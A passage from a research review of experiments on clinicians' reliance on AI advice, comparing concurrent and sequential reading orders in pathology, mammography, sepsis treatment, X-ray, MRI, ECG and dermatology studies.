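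Later research has not produced a dependable way to make people rely on AI only when it is right. Among the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the intervention helped in seven, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. The interventions varied, so these counts do not show whether cognitive forcing itself works.

### Teams that receive advice early or late

*Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, reports two laboratory experiments in which teams made predictions with algorithmic advice. Teams that received the advice earlier made better decisions because they adopted it more readily, but they put less effort into working out together what the problem was and how the available information related to the outcome.

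The second experiment also varied the quality of the algorithm. When the algorithm was poor, early advice made teams perform worse, because they relied on it more and had done less of the thinking that might have exposed its mistakes. The earlier model showed the same reversal with a weaker AI.

The working paper favors delaying advice partly because a team that reasons through a problem together builds expertise for the next one. Hospital specialists who meet to discuss a patient face the same choice about when to show the AI output. Showing it early may be fine for a routine case with a reliable system, but if a department does this every week, its junior members could learn less from the discussion.

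### What carries over to clinicians

The accuracy results are the least likely to carry over to clinicians. In all these experiments with individuals, the algorithm was more accurate than unaided people, often by a lot. Without help, Green and Chen's workers did no better on defendants than someone answering 50% every time, and the meal workers found the right ingredient 42% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI. People that far behind gain from almost anything that moves them towards the algorithm's answers. An experienced radiologist may be as good as the software and would have less to learn from 40 of its answers, so the training effect that accounts for most of Green and Chen's gain would probably be smaller.

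The re-arrest and loan tasks also involve no visual search, because everything relevant is in a short paragraph. They therefore can't show whether an unaided first look protects a reader from missing an unmarked nodule. The task with meal photographs comes closer to visual search, but workers chose from a list of about ten ingredients.

Experts may respond to advice differently from lay people. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that experienced professionals relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. If clinicians do the same, relying too little on AI is a bigger danger for them than relying too much, and asking them for a provisional judgment could make it worse. The possibility that experts respond differently was also one reason Fogliato and colleagues gave for running their later experiment with veterinary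 radiologists, who may have deeply ingrained ways of reaching a decision.

Some researchers, however, think such results may also apply to experts. Buçinca and colleagues expect theirs to generalise because experts also take mental shortcuts, even in critical decisions. In the re-arrest study, Fogliato and colleagues said they would not be surprised if judges' risk predictions showed largely the same pattern as the workers'. Researchers have rarely tested this. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used novices.

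Participants had little money at stake. A perfect prediction earned five cents in Green and Chen's experiment and 20 cents in the re-arrest study, where workers spent a median of ten seconds on each assessment. About 900 of the 1,438 people who tried the re-arrest survey failed an attention check and could not continue. Clinicians have far stronger reasons to check advice carefully, which should reduce overreliance in either order. But they also have stronger reasons to defend an answer once they have recorded it.

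Risk predictions are also only part of a decision. Fogliato and colleagues compared their workers' answers with the sentences judges had actually given. Judges had jailed 68% of people charged with drug felonies and 21% of those charged with drug misdemeanours, although the two groups had nearly equal re-arrest rates. Doctors likewise consider the consequences of being wrong, and may order a biopsy even when the chance of cancer is small. Advice may therefore shift a doctor's estimate without changing the treatment, although even a small shift may sometimes be enough to change it.

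Time pressure also works differently in clinical practice. In the re-arrest study, workers who answered twice took 14.9 minutes to judge all 40 offenders, compared with 11.4 minutes for the concurrent group, or about eight extra seconds for each case with an algorithm. They could not skip the first answer, and the experimenters did not tell them that only the revised one would affect their pay. A clinician with a long worklist knows that the final report is what counts and can hurry through the first reading.

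The finding most likely to hold for clinicians is that wrong advice can make people less accurate than they would have been alone. This effect requires only that people sometimes accept an answer without fully checking it, and experts do this too. The effect may be smaller for clinicians, because a specialist who knows what a benign cyst looks like has better grounds for rejecting a bad suggestion than a worker estimating the carbohydrates in a meal.

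## Experiments in which clinicians received wrong AI advice

Clinicians also follow AI advice when it is wrong. In experiments with pathologists, radiologists and intensive-care physicians, researchers made some of the AI's advice wrong and counted how often participants accepted it. Most of these experiments used only one reading order, so they measure overreliance but can't show how much of it another order would have prevented.

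### Tumour cells, estimated twice

Before a laboratory analyses the DNA of a tumour sample, a pathologist estimates what share of its cells are tumour cells. If the true share is lower than the estimate, the test can miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment. Counting every cell would take too long, so pathologists judge by eye, and they often disagree.

Rosbach and colleagues gave this task to 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. Each expert estimated the percentage for 20 image patches without AI, then again after a two-week washout with the AI's percentage on the screen. In both rounds, they had a ten-second limit per patch on half of the patches. The AI was a real system that was highly accurate on about half of the patches and made substantial errors on the others.

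One method of DNA sequencing needs at least 25% tumour cells, so an estimate counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value. In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, experts switched to the AI's side of the 25% threshold. The switch made the estimate correct in 29 cases and wrong in 38 (negative consultations, 7% of the AI-assisted estimates).

Yet the AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. Both results are possible because changing an estimate from 26% to 24% hardly affects the average error but can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

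The 7% is a share of all the estimates, including those in which a negative consultation was impossible because the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. If there were, for example, 100 estimates in which the expert was right alone and the AI was wrong, the experts gave up their correct answer in 38% of them.

Rosbach and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that predicts each final estimate from the expert's unaided estimate and the AI's. The expert's estimate got a weight of 0.55 and the AI's got 0.44. They call this moderate anchoring, but near-equal weights were not obviously a mistake, because the AI was closer to the truth than the unaided expert in 297 cases and further away in 234. The AI's weight was also higher when its estimate was closer than the expert's (0.74) than when it was further away (0.30).

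### What two readings weeks apart can show

A washout design records the unaided answer that concurrent reading lacks, but people don't always give the same answer twice. A pathologist who estimates 27% one week may estimate 23% two weeks later without any help. If 27% was on the correct side of the cutoff and both 23% and the AI's estimate were on the wrong side, the pathologist will seem to have followed the AI. The 38 mistakes and the 29 improvements probably both include some changes of this kind. A second unaided round would have shown how many, but the experts did only one.

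Drift may also make the experts look better at judging advice than they were. The cases in which the AI was more accurate than the expert's first estimate include many where that estimate was unusually bad. A second estimate would probably have been better, and so closer to the AI's, even without the advice. That movement appears in the model as weight given to the AI.

In sequential reading, the two answers are only minutes apart, so drift is a smaller problem. But the first answer may influence the second, as in the experiments where people hesitated to change an answer they had given. A washout design avoids most of that influence, but it only compares reading with AI to reading without it. It does not show what the same pathologists would have done if they had seen the AI's estimate immediately after recording their own.

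### Older estimates

Rosbach and colleagues note that their 7% falls within the 6% to 11% range that Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reported in a 2012 review of automation bias. The relevant studies in that review mostly involved choices between a few options, and few of them used images. Goddard's 2012 doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, contains a longer version of the review, which found 74 relevant studies, fewer than half of them from healthcare. In four studies of CAD, inaccurate output lowered both sensitivity and specificity, but some other researchers looked for automation bias with CAD and found none.

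Lyell and Coiera's 2017 review reported that wrong advice increased wrong clinical judgments by 26% in relative terms. If clinicians would have been wrong in 20 of 100 cases without the wrong advice, they would be wrong in about 25 with it. The 26% is therefore a different quantity from the 7%. Both reviews cover systems from before the current generation of AI, so neither figure is a forecast for today's software.

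### Cancers the AI left unmarked

An experiment published in *Radiology* in July 2026 tested what happens when the AI misses a cancer. The test set had 60 mammograms (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). The AI missed a cancer in 14 of them and raised a false alarm in another 14. The ten readers worked in Britain's National Health Service and had a median of 14 years' experience (*Automation bias in action*, 2026, a conference abstract on the experiment).

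AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers' median sensitivity was 39% when the AI missed the cancer, compared with 71% when they read without AI. At those rates, a typical reader would find ten of the 14 cancers alone and only five or six with the AI. Eye tracking suggests this was partly because readers looked less often and for less time when the AI had left a cancer unmarked.

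*Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a 2017 experiment with medical students, cites studies in which people followed wrong automated advice even after opening the information that contradicted it. It also notes that training people about automation bias and prompting them to check the advice have had little success. If so, telling radiologists to search the unmarked areas carefully may do less than hiding the AI's marks until they have searched.

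### Moving part of the way

Clinicians choosing a treatment have more room to follow an AI's advice in part than readers in mammogram tests, who mostly accept or reject the AI's answer. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested 228 American critical-care physicians on difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each case, the physicians chose one of 14 to 16 plans that combined an amount of intravenous fluid with drugs that raise blood pressure. Five sepsis experts had already rated every plan without seeing the AI's advice.

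Each physician got one of three kinds of advice: a single recommended treatment, a few options to consider, or a few options to avoid. They got no advice on one randomly chosen case. The experiment varied the kind of advice but not when it appeared.

Physicians chose the plan that the AI would have recommended in 8.0% of decisions when they worked without AI, and in 26.8% when they saw the recommendation. The increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice.

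The physicians' decisions were better than that suggests. With a single recommendation, they chose one of the best-rated plans 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the AI. Many adjusted the AI's plan, typically by keeping its fluids and changing its drugs. They chose plans one step away from the AI's less often than unaided physicians did when the advice was good (21.3% against 48.7%) and somewhat more often when it was poor (38.8% against 25.5%), although the second difference could be due to chance. When the advice was poor, plans one step away were also far more likely to be among the best-rated than plans further away.

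Recording only whether physicians accepted the recommendation would have shown the overreliance but missed the adjustments. Seven physicians wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient, and five of these had seen a single recommendation. Sivaraman and colleagues had expected the less prescriptive kinds of advice to protect independent reasoning better, but physicians given options to avoid chose a best-rated plan only 42.9% of the time, compared with 47.1% for unaided physicians. None of the three kinds of advice led to a rate significantly different from that of unaided physicians.

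In the records of 6,928 patients, the same AI's recommendations had better estimated outcomes on average than the treating doctors' decisions. That advantage disappeared when patients had abnormal results in many organ systems or when the plausible treatments differed widely. In the earlier accuracy model, the better reading order depends on how accurate the AI is, so with the same tool, concurrent reading might work better for routine patients and sequential reading for the hardest ones.

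### Marks from a colleague or a machine

In double reading, two radiologists examine each screening mammogram. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, gave the first reading to a commercial AI in about half of cases and to one of five radiologists in the rest. They call the cases read first by the AI "AI-first", a term other studies use differently. Four other radiologists then reviewed the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer, with a box around everything the first reader had found suspicious. All the boxes looked alike, and the second readers were told whether the AI or a radiologist had drawn them in only half of cases. They could accept a box, dismiss it or add one.

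On its own, the AI was about as sensitive as the radiologists but raised more false alarms, with a specificity of 71.5% compared with 84.5%. The second readers removed some of these false alarms, but the final decision was still correct for fewer breasts when the AI had read first (80.8%) than when a radiologist had (85.0%).

The second readers were nevertheless better at correcting the AI than at correcting colleagues. After adjusting for whether the first reading was right, Sossavi and colleagues found that the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reading came from the AI as when it came from a colleague. They conclude that radiologists scrutinise AI more closely. Telling the second readers that the marks came from AI raised their correction rate from 13.6% to 19.1%, which supports this. But some of the AI's mistakes were also easy to spot. The second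 readers corrected 63% of its marks on large, harmless calcium deposits and only 21% of its marks on benign masses.

These results make it harder to justify judging a procedure by its overreliance. The radiologists were less likely to accept the AI's errors than their colleagues' errors, but they were still less accurate with the AI because it gave them more errors to catch. They also dismissed 13 AI marks that were on real cancers.

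### Heatmaps and wrong advice

Many AI systems add a heatmap, a coloured overlay that shows which parts of an image most influenced the output. *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, an AuntMinnieEurope commentary on training, warns that a heatmap can make a wrong assessment feel more convincing. Heatmaps had the opposite effect in an experiment by Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*.

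AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes a study in which six breast radiologists each read 200 mammograms alone, with AI, and with AI plus heatmaps, at least a month apart. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category on a scale modelled on BI-RADS, the standard scale for grading how suspicious a mammogram looks. They also varied whether the recommendation came before or after the radiologist's own decision. The table gives the share of altered recommendations that misled the radiologists.

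| When the AI's recommendation appeared | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Before the radiologist's decision | 36.1% | 17.8% |
| After the radiologist's first reading | 33.9% | 17.2% |

Heatmaps cut the error rate by about half in both orders, but there are two reasons for caution. The radiologists seem to have used the heatmaps in their last round, after reading the same mammograms twice. And if the heatmaps still came from the unaltered AI, they may have contradicted the altered recommendations. When an AI makes a real mistake, its heatmap comes from the same faulty analysis and might not contradict its recommendation.

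The order made almost no difference. Wrong advice misled the radiologists in 65 of 180 cases when they saw it before making their own reading and in 61 of 180 when they saw it afterwards. With counts this small, a true difference of ten percentage points could have gone unnoticed. The two rates also differ slightly in what they measure, because the second includes only cases where the radiologist was right at first and then changed to the wrong answer, while the first may include some that the radiologist would have got wrong anyway. This would make early advice look more harmful than it was.

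AuntMinnieEurope nonetheless reports the suggestion that a safer workflow may need a first reading without AI, recorded in writing. That may be good advice for other reasons, such as learning from disagreements, but these numbers are weak evidence that it would stop people from following wrong advice.

### Time pressure and experience

The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment relied more on the AI when they had ten seconds for each patch. The weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight on their own fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Negative consultations were equally frequent with and without the time limit, at 19 in 280 estimates. The average error in these cases was larger under time pressure, at 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4, but this could be chance because there were only 19 cases in each condition and the errors varied widely.

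Relying more on the AI when rushed may have been sensible, because the time limit added 1.7 points to the experts' average error when they worked alone but only 0.5 points when they had the AI. A countdown does not fully reproduce the pressure of a busy clinic, which comes from the number of cases waiting. In the 2017 prescribing experiment, neither interruptions nor more complex tasks changed how much the medical students over-relied on the software.

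More experienced clinicians generally follow AI less. On a reliance scale from 0 to 1, Rosbach and colleagues found a drop of 0.06 for each step up through four bands of experience, or 0.18 between experts with under five years and those with over 15. They acknowledge that experienced experts may also underuse accurate advice. Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied slightly less on the AI. Those who relied on it more were also more confident in their AI-assisted estimates, possibly because agreeing with the AI made them more confident.

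The largest effects of experience come from an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested BI-RADS categories that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

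| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists' experience made a large difference when the AI's suggestions were wrong, but very little when they were right. The gap between the two columns reflects both the harm from wrong suggestions and the help from right ones. Only a comparison with unaided readings of the same mammograms could separate the two effects.

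The difference by experience level was smaller in the mammography experiment with heatmaps. When advice came first and without a heatmap, it misled the least experienced radiologists in 41.7% of altered cases and the most experienced in 30.0%. Each group had only two people.

### From overreliance to a choice of order

Experiments like these need a lot of wrong advice to produce enough errors to count. In the *Radiology* experiment, the AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 mammograms, far more often than a hospital would tolerate. The drop in sensitivity from 71% to 39% applies only to cancers that the AI misses, so its importance in practice depends on how many cancers the AI misses.

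Suppose an AI marks 900 of every 1,000 cancers and misses the other 100. If concurrent readers do as badly on the missed cancers as the readers in that experiment, they find 39 of them, 32 fewer than the 71 they would find without AI. Suppose also that the AI's marks help them find 40 cancers they would otherwise have overlooked. Despite severe overreliance, they then find eight more cancers in total than they would without AI.

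Suppose that sequential reading halves the loss to 16 cancers but also halves the gain to 20, because radiologists are reluctant to change a recorded answer. They would then find four more cancers than without AI, half the benefit of concurrent reading. If, with the same overreliance, correct marks had helped concurrent readers with only 20 cancers, those readers would find 12 fewer than without AI and sequential readers only six fewer, so sequential reading would be the better choice.

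## Image-reading experiments that compared the two orders

To learn whether sequential reading prevents more errors than it causes, researchers must give the same AI to comparable clinicians in both orders. In the mammogram study with secretly altered recommendations, the order made almost no difference. Other researchers have compared the orders on X-rays of dogs, knee scans, heart tracings, skin photographs and videos of people swallowing. Concurrent readers were much more accurate than sequential readers on the heart tracings, and about as accurate on the X-rays and skin photographs. The result for the knee scans depended on whether a heatmap came with the advice, and for the swallowing videos it depended on how hard the case was.

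### X-rays of dogs

Fogliato and colleagues assigned 11 of their 19 veterinary radiologists to concurrent reading and eight to sequential reading. Both groups had a median of nine years' experience. Everyone read the same 40 X-rays and judged 33 findings on each, giving 1,320 yes-or-no answers per person. The reference answers came from earlier readings by 10 to 13 radiologists, and a finding counted as present if at least half of them had reported it. By that standard, only 91 of the 1,320 possible findings were present.

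| | AI alone | Concurrent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI's | | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings that radiologists reported | | 71% | 65% |
| Unflagged findings that radiologists reported | | 7% | 8% |
| Accuracy | 94% | 91% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 82% | 84% | 83% |
| Specificity | 94% | 92% | 91% |
| Accuracy on low-disagreement findings, AI right | | 96% | 94% |
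| Accuracy on low-disagreement findings, AI wrong | | 62% | 66% |

Concurrent readers agreed with the AI slightly more often, because they accepted more of its flags and reported slightly fewer of the findings it had not flagged. The one-point difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Accuracy is also a poor measure here, because few findings were present. A radiologist who left every answer at its default of "no" would have scored 93%, better than either group and almost as good as the AI.

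The last two rows of the table cover only findings on which the lead radiologist expected colleagues to agree, so the reference answers there are more trustworthy. In these rows, concurrent readers did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, which is the trade-off in the earlier accuracy model. Taken at face value, the percentages favour concurrent reading whenever the AI is right on more than two-thirds of findings, as this AI was by a wide margin. But the 66% has a standard error of four points, which is as large as the gap between the groups.

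The detailed results are less consistent with anchoring. When the AI correctly flagged one of these low-disagreement findings, concurrent readers missed it slightly more often than sequential readers (11% versus 8%). The concurrent readers' advantage came from raising fewer false alarms about findings the AI correctly left unflagged.

### The jump at 60%

The clearest sign of anchoring comes from the red triangles, which marked findings that the AI rated at a likelihood of 60% or more. A likelihood of 59% is almost the same evidence as 61%, so radiologists who used only the likelihoods would report findings at either level about equally often. If the triangle itself influences radiologists, the share of findings they report should jump at 60%.

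Fogliato and colleagues estimated the jump in reporting at the threshold with a regression that also allowed reporting to rise steadily with the AI's likelihood rating. The jump was 24 percentage points for concurrent readers and 11 for sequential readers, and chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large. The raw figures were similar, with concurrent readers reporting 20% of the findings rated just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it, and sequential readers reporting 25% and 40%.

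The triangles probably did not cause all of the sequential readers' jump. These radiologists changed few answers after the triangles appeared, and the changes raised the share of flagged findings they reported by only about four points on average. Much of the 11-point jump must already have been in their provisional answers, perhaps because the true chance of a finding rises faster around 60% than a straight line allows. The concurrent readers' 24-point jump presumably includes the same distortion, so the 13-point difference between the groups is a better estimate of how much more the triangles influenced the concurrent readers.

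The order mattered less for findings that the lead radiologist had classed as critical, meaning the animal needed immediate care. When the AI flagged a critical finding, concurrent readers reported it 67% of the time and sequential readers 65%. For non-critical findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists worked harder on the critical findings and thought less about the triangles. That would be reassuring, because anchoring would be weakest where mistakes are most dangerous. However, the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the main results, and 19 people are too few to settle the question.

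### Seventy changes in 10,560 answers

The eight sequential readers changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers after seeing the AI output, or about one for every four or five X-rays. This was about 5% of the answers on which they had disagreed with the AI. In 47 of the changes, they added a finding that the AI had flagged, and in 18 they withdrew a finding that it had not flagged.

The sequential readers' final answers were therefore almost the same as their unaided ones. In effect, Fogliato and colleagues compared radiologists who used an AI with radiologists who saw its output but mostly didn't use it.

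The published percentages allow a rough check on whether the radiologists were right to change so little. Each sequential reader rejected about 51 of the AI's roughly 145 flags. Since they missed only about 15 of the 91 true findings in total, at least 36 of those rejections were correct. Nearly half of the AI's flags were false alarms, so the radiologists had good reason to be sceptical of them.

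Sequential readers did worse with findings they had reported but the AI had not flagged. Each reader kept about 94 of these, but the AI had missed only about 16 true findings, so at least 78 of the 94 were false alarms by the majority-vote standard. Readers withdrew only about one in 40 of their unflagged findings but accepted about one in ten of the AI flags they had first disagreed with. They seem to have used the AI mainly to check for findings they had missed, although it was more useful for identifying findings they had reported unnecessarily.

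Scoring radiologists against a majority vote may be unfair, though. If one radiologist notices a faint abnormality that most colleagues overlook, their finding counts as a false alarm. The researchers chose X-rays on which the earlier readers disagreed a lot, to make the task harder and anchoring easier to detect. Some of the "false alarms" on these images may be real abnormalities, and nobody can tell which without surgery or a better scan.

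### Speed and second opinions

Sequential reading did not take noticeably longer. The median time per X-ray was 152 seconds for concurrent readers and 139 for sequential readers, and the averages were 189 and 191 seconds. Reading speeds varied so much between people that sequential reading could still be a minute slower in general. Sequential readers often spent very little time on the AI output once it appeared, which would explain both the similar times and the small number of changes.

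Sequential readers nevertheless felt that the AI slowed them down. When asked whether it made them faster, their average rating was 2.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.2 for concurrent readers. They found it useful on 17% of the X-rays, compared with 36% for concurrent readers, and this gap was wider at the end of the experiment than at the beginning. One complaint was that a wrong flag made participants look for something that wasn't there.

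Concurrent readers were also more likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they reported a finding that the AI had not flagged (11% of the time, versus 6% for sequential readers). For critical findings, the figures were 22% and 9%. These rates are uncertain because some participants never asked at all. Still, they count against the argument that a provisional judgment makes clinicians take disagreement more seriously, since sequential readers could see more clearly where they and the AI differed but asked for a colleague's opinion less often.

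The experiment has several limitations. Fogliato and colleagues estimated beforehand that they had about a 60% chance of detecting a one-point difference in agreement with the AI. They also treated results as significant at the 0.1 level, so the difference in accepted flags, with a p-value of 0.07, would not be significant at the usual 0.05 level. The radiologists saw a single image of each dog with no medical history, and knew that no animal's treatment depended on their answers. A doctor reading a human patient's scans would have more information to compare with the AI's output and more reason to check its answers.

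### Knee scans and heart tracings

In *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) ran two experiments with doctors and concluded that concurrent reading was more accurate. They called this order "AI-first", but the AI's diagnosis appeared on the same page as the case.

In the first experiment, 12 Italian radiologists looked for abnormalities in 240 magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of knees. Each read half of the scans concurrently and half sequentially. For half of the scans in each set, the AI's diagnosis came with a heatmap. The AI was simulated, and its diagnoses were right for 80% of the scans.

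In the second experiment, 44 cardiology residents and specialists diagnosed 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs), tracings of the heart's electrical activity. Each doctor used only one order, with 21 reading sequentially and 23 concurrently. A simulated AI gave the right diagnosis 70% of the time, including in all of the first five cases, so that early mistakes would not make the doctors distrust it. After answering with the AI's diagnosis in view, the doctors saw a written explanation for it and could revise their answer. A cardiologist had written the explanations and made 40% of them wrong or not fully relevant, but the doctors believed the AI had written them.

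| Share of cases right | Unaided | Sequential | Sequential with explanation | Concurrent | Concurrent with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI, 4 less expert radiologists | 77% | 84% | 73% | 81% | 83% |
| Knee MRI, 8 more expert radiologists | 81% | 85% | 80% | 85% | 86% |
| ECG, novices | 45% | 63% | 67% | 83% | 82% |
| ECG, experts | 66% | 68% | 69% | 82% | 82% |

On the knee scans, concurrent reading was significantly more accurate than sequential reading when Cabitza and colleagues combined the results with and without heatmaps. But the whole advantage came from the scans with heatmaps. When the two groups of radiologists are weighted by size, accuracy without heatmaps was about 85% for sequential reading and 84% for concurrent reading. With heatmaps, the figures were 78% and 85%. This experiment therefore gives a hospital whose software shows only a diagnosis no reason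 to prefer concurrent reading.

Heatmaps did the most harm to less expert radiologists who read sequentially. They were right 84% of the time without heatmaps and 73% with them, and the 73% was worse than when they worked alone. When radiologists at either level of expertise first answered correctly and the AI then gave a wrong answer, they were more likely to abandon their own if the AI's came with a heatmap. Cabitza and colleagues think that explanations make an AI more persuasive whether it is right or wrong, but that doesn't explain why the heatmaps hurt only people who had already answered. With 12 radiologists and 60 scans in each condition, chance or a harder batch of scans may be part of the reason, and no comparison between two individual conditions was statistically significant.

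This doesn't necessarily conflict with the mammography experiment in which heatmaps helped radiologists reject altered recommendations, since those heatmaps may have contradicted the advice.

Written explanations made less difference to accuracy in the ECG experiment. Sequential readers who saw them gave up more correct answers when the AI was wrong but corrected more of their own mistakes when it was right, and they were slightly more accurate overall.

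### An ECG result that is almost too good

On the ECGs, concurrent readers were more accurate than sequential readers, by 20 percentage points for novices and 14 for experts when no explanation was involved. No other experiment with clinicians reading images found a difference nearly this large. The novices' result deserves scrutiny because they scored 83% with an AI that was right only 70% of the time.

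If the novices' mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, a novice who accepted all of the AI's right diagnoses and ignored all of its wrong ones would be right in the 70% of cases where the AI was right and in 45% of the other 30%, for a total of 83.5%. To reach 83%, the novices would have had to show almost no overreliance or underreliance, which nobody has seen in comparable experiments.

More likely, something else helped them. The AI may have made its mistakes on easier cases. Researchers who simulate an AI choose which cases it gets wrong, and novices can correct more of its errors if those cases are easy for people. Real AI is more likely to fail on cases that people also find hard. Or the concurrent readers may have been better at reading ECGs. Cabitza and colleagues randomly formed two groups with equivalent expertise, but they recorded unaided answers only in the sequential group, so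 nobody can compare the groups' unaided accuracy.

Cabitza and colleagues offer a psychological explanation. Doctors who have committed to a diagnosis may defend it when the AI disagrees and relax when it agrees, whereas those who see the AI's diagnosis first may treat it as someone else's hunch and examine it more critically. The claim about commitment fits the experts, who gained only two points from the AI after answering on their own. The claim about closer examination is harder to believe, because clinicians in other studies often accepted wrong advice they saw at the start.

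Despite their results, Cabitza and colleagues recommend sequential reading when a hospital first introduces AI, and at regular intervals afterwards. The provisional answers doctors give before seeing the AI's output show how well they perform without it, whether their skills are declining, and how often the AI changes a decision for the worse. A hospital could collect enough of this information by having doctors read sequentially for an occasional week and concurrently the rest of the time.

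### Skin photographs

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested both orders on 153 primary care physicians, many more clinicians than in the other experiments. Each physician looked at 12 photographs of skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. The AI was correct about 79% of the time. Some physicians saw only its diagnosis and confidence, while others also saw a heatmap, similar photographs or an explanation written by a large language model.

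The sequential readers answered alone and then again with the AI. To give everyone two attempts, Xu and colleagues also asked the concurrent readers to answer twice, first with the AI's diagnosis shown and then with it hidden. By the second answer, both groups had seen the same information, and their accuracy did not differ significantly. The uncertainty in the estimate allows a difference of up to nine percentage points in one direction or five in the other. A parallel experiment, in which 623 members of the public tried to tell melanoma from harmless moles, also found no difference, with a margin of only about two and a half points.

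Xu and colleagues still call their results "clear evidence" for sequential reading, because more of the concurrent readers seemed to defer to the AI. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's DBMI about the study's publication in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, Xu says the effect on physicians was especially strong when they saw language-model explanations first. The share of fully deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher in that condition than among sequential readers.

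This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the 153 physicians were spread over eight conditions. Each condition had about 19 people, so 19 percentage points is about four of them. The definition of deference is also a problem, because Xu and colleagues counted physicians as deferential if they misdiagnosed every photograph that the AI misdiagnosed. Each physician saw only two or three such photographs, and unaided physicians put the right diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time. At that rate, about three in four would have counted as deferential even if they had ignored the AI.

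The finding that wrong advice hardly affected the physicians' accuracy is also less reassuring because their accuracy was low to begin with, so they had few correct answers to lose.

### Swallowing videos and professional identity

Experts may resist advice that comes after their own answer because it challenges their standing. *The Devil's Advocate*, a seminar abstract published by the business school of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, makes this argument based on an experiment with 30 experienced physiatrists (rehabilitation doctors). Each doctor diagnosed swallowing disorders from video in both orders, which removes a weakness of the X-ray and ECG experiments, where one group may have contained better readers.

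Sequential reading helped on cases of medium difficulty, where the physiatrists seem to have used their disagreement with the AI to reconsider. On difficult cases it could make them less accurate. Concurrent reading reduced their resistance to the AI but carried a risk of automation bias on simpler tasks. The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size or the AI's accuracy, so we can't compare how large they are with the other results.

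According to the abstract, an AI that contradicts a recorded diagnosis threatens a doctor's professional identity, particularly if the doctor is senior and used to deciding alone. This is plausible, but it can explain only part of what might go wrong on difficult cases. A doctor who resists the AI keeps the provisional diagnosis, and so is as accurate as before. Resistance can therefore make sequential readers less accurate than concurrent readers, who accept more of the AI's right answers, but not less accurate than they were unaided, unless they abandon a correct diagnosis because the AI gave the same one.

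People with no professional standing to protect, such as Kunar's volunteers and the students guessing calories, show the same reluctance. Professional identity may add to it in doctors, but the reluctance must also have a more general cause.

Results with other clinicians give mixed support to the identity explanation. Professional pride should matter most for critical findings, since a radiologist's reputation depends more on them than on minor abnormalities. Yet Fogliato and colleagues found no sign that their sequential readers were more or less willing to revise an answer when a finding was critical or hard to interpret. The ECG experiment fits the explanation better. After participants had answered alone, seeing the AI's output raised novices' accuracy by 18 percentage points and experts' by two. But the experts were already almost as accurate as the AI, so they also had a better reason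 to trust themselves.

Resisting the AI also reduces accuracy only if the AI is more often right than the doctor when they disagree, which is uncertain for difficult swallowing videos. In *Multi-Center Validation of Artificial Intelligence-Based Video Analysis Platform for Automatic Evaluation*, a different system for reading swallowing videos had an accuracy of 76% for aspiration (food or liquid passing below the vocal cords) and 66% for penetration (food or liquid entering the airway but staying above the cords). A senior physiatrist might well be right to distrust such a system on a difficult case.

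Researchers could test the identity explanation more directly by deleting some provisional answers before the AI output appears, so that nobody could see a reversal. If senior doctors then revised more often, the threat to their standing would be a likely reason for their reluctance to revise. Researchers could also tell some doctors that the advice came from a colleague. Recording what physicians say while they diagnose, as Yin, Ngiam and colleagues did in *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, might show whether they feel challenged or are just unconvinced.

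### AI quality, difficulty and willingness to revise

Under the earlier accuracy model, concurrent reading should work best when the AI is much more accurate than the clinician. The experimental results fit this prediction only loosely.

| | Accuracy of AI | Accuracy of unaided clinicians | More accurate order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog X-rays | 94% | about 90% | concurrent, by 1 point |
| Knee MRI, no heatmap | 80% | about 80% | sequential, by 1 point |
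| Knee MRI, heatmap | 80% | about 80% | concurrent, by 7 points |
| ECG, novices, no explanation | 70% | 45% | concurrent, by 20 points |
| ECG, experts, no explanation | 70% | 66% | concurrent, by 14 points |
| Skin photographs | 79% | 11.5% | no clear difference |

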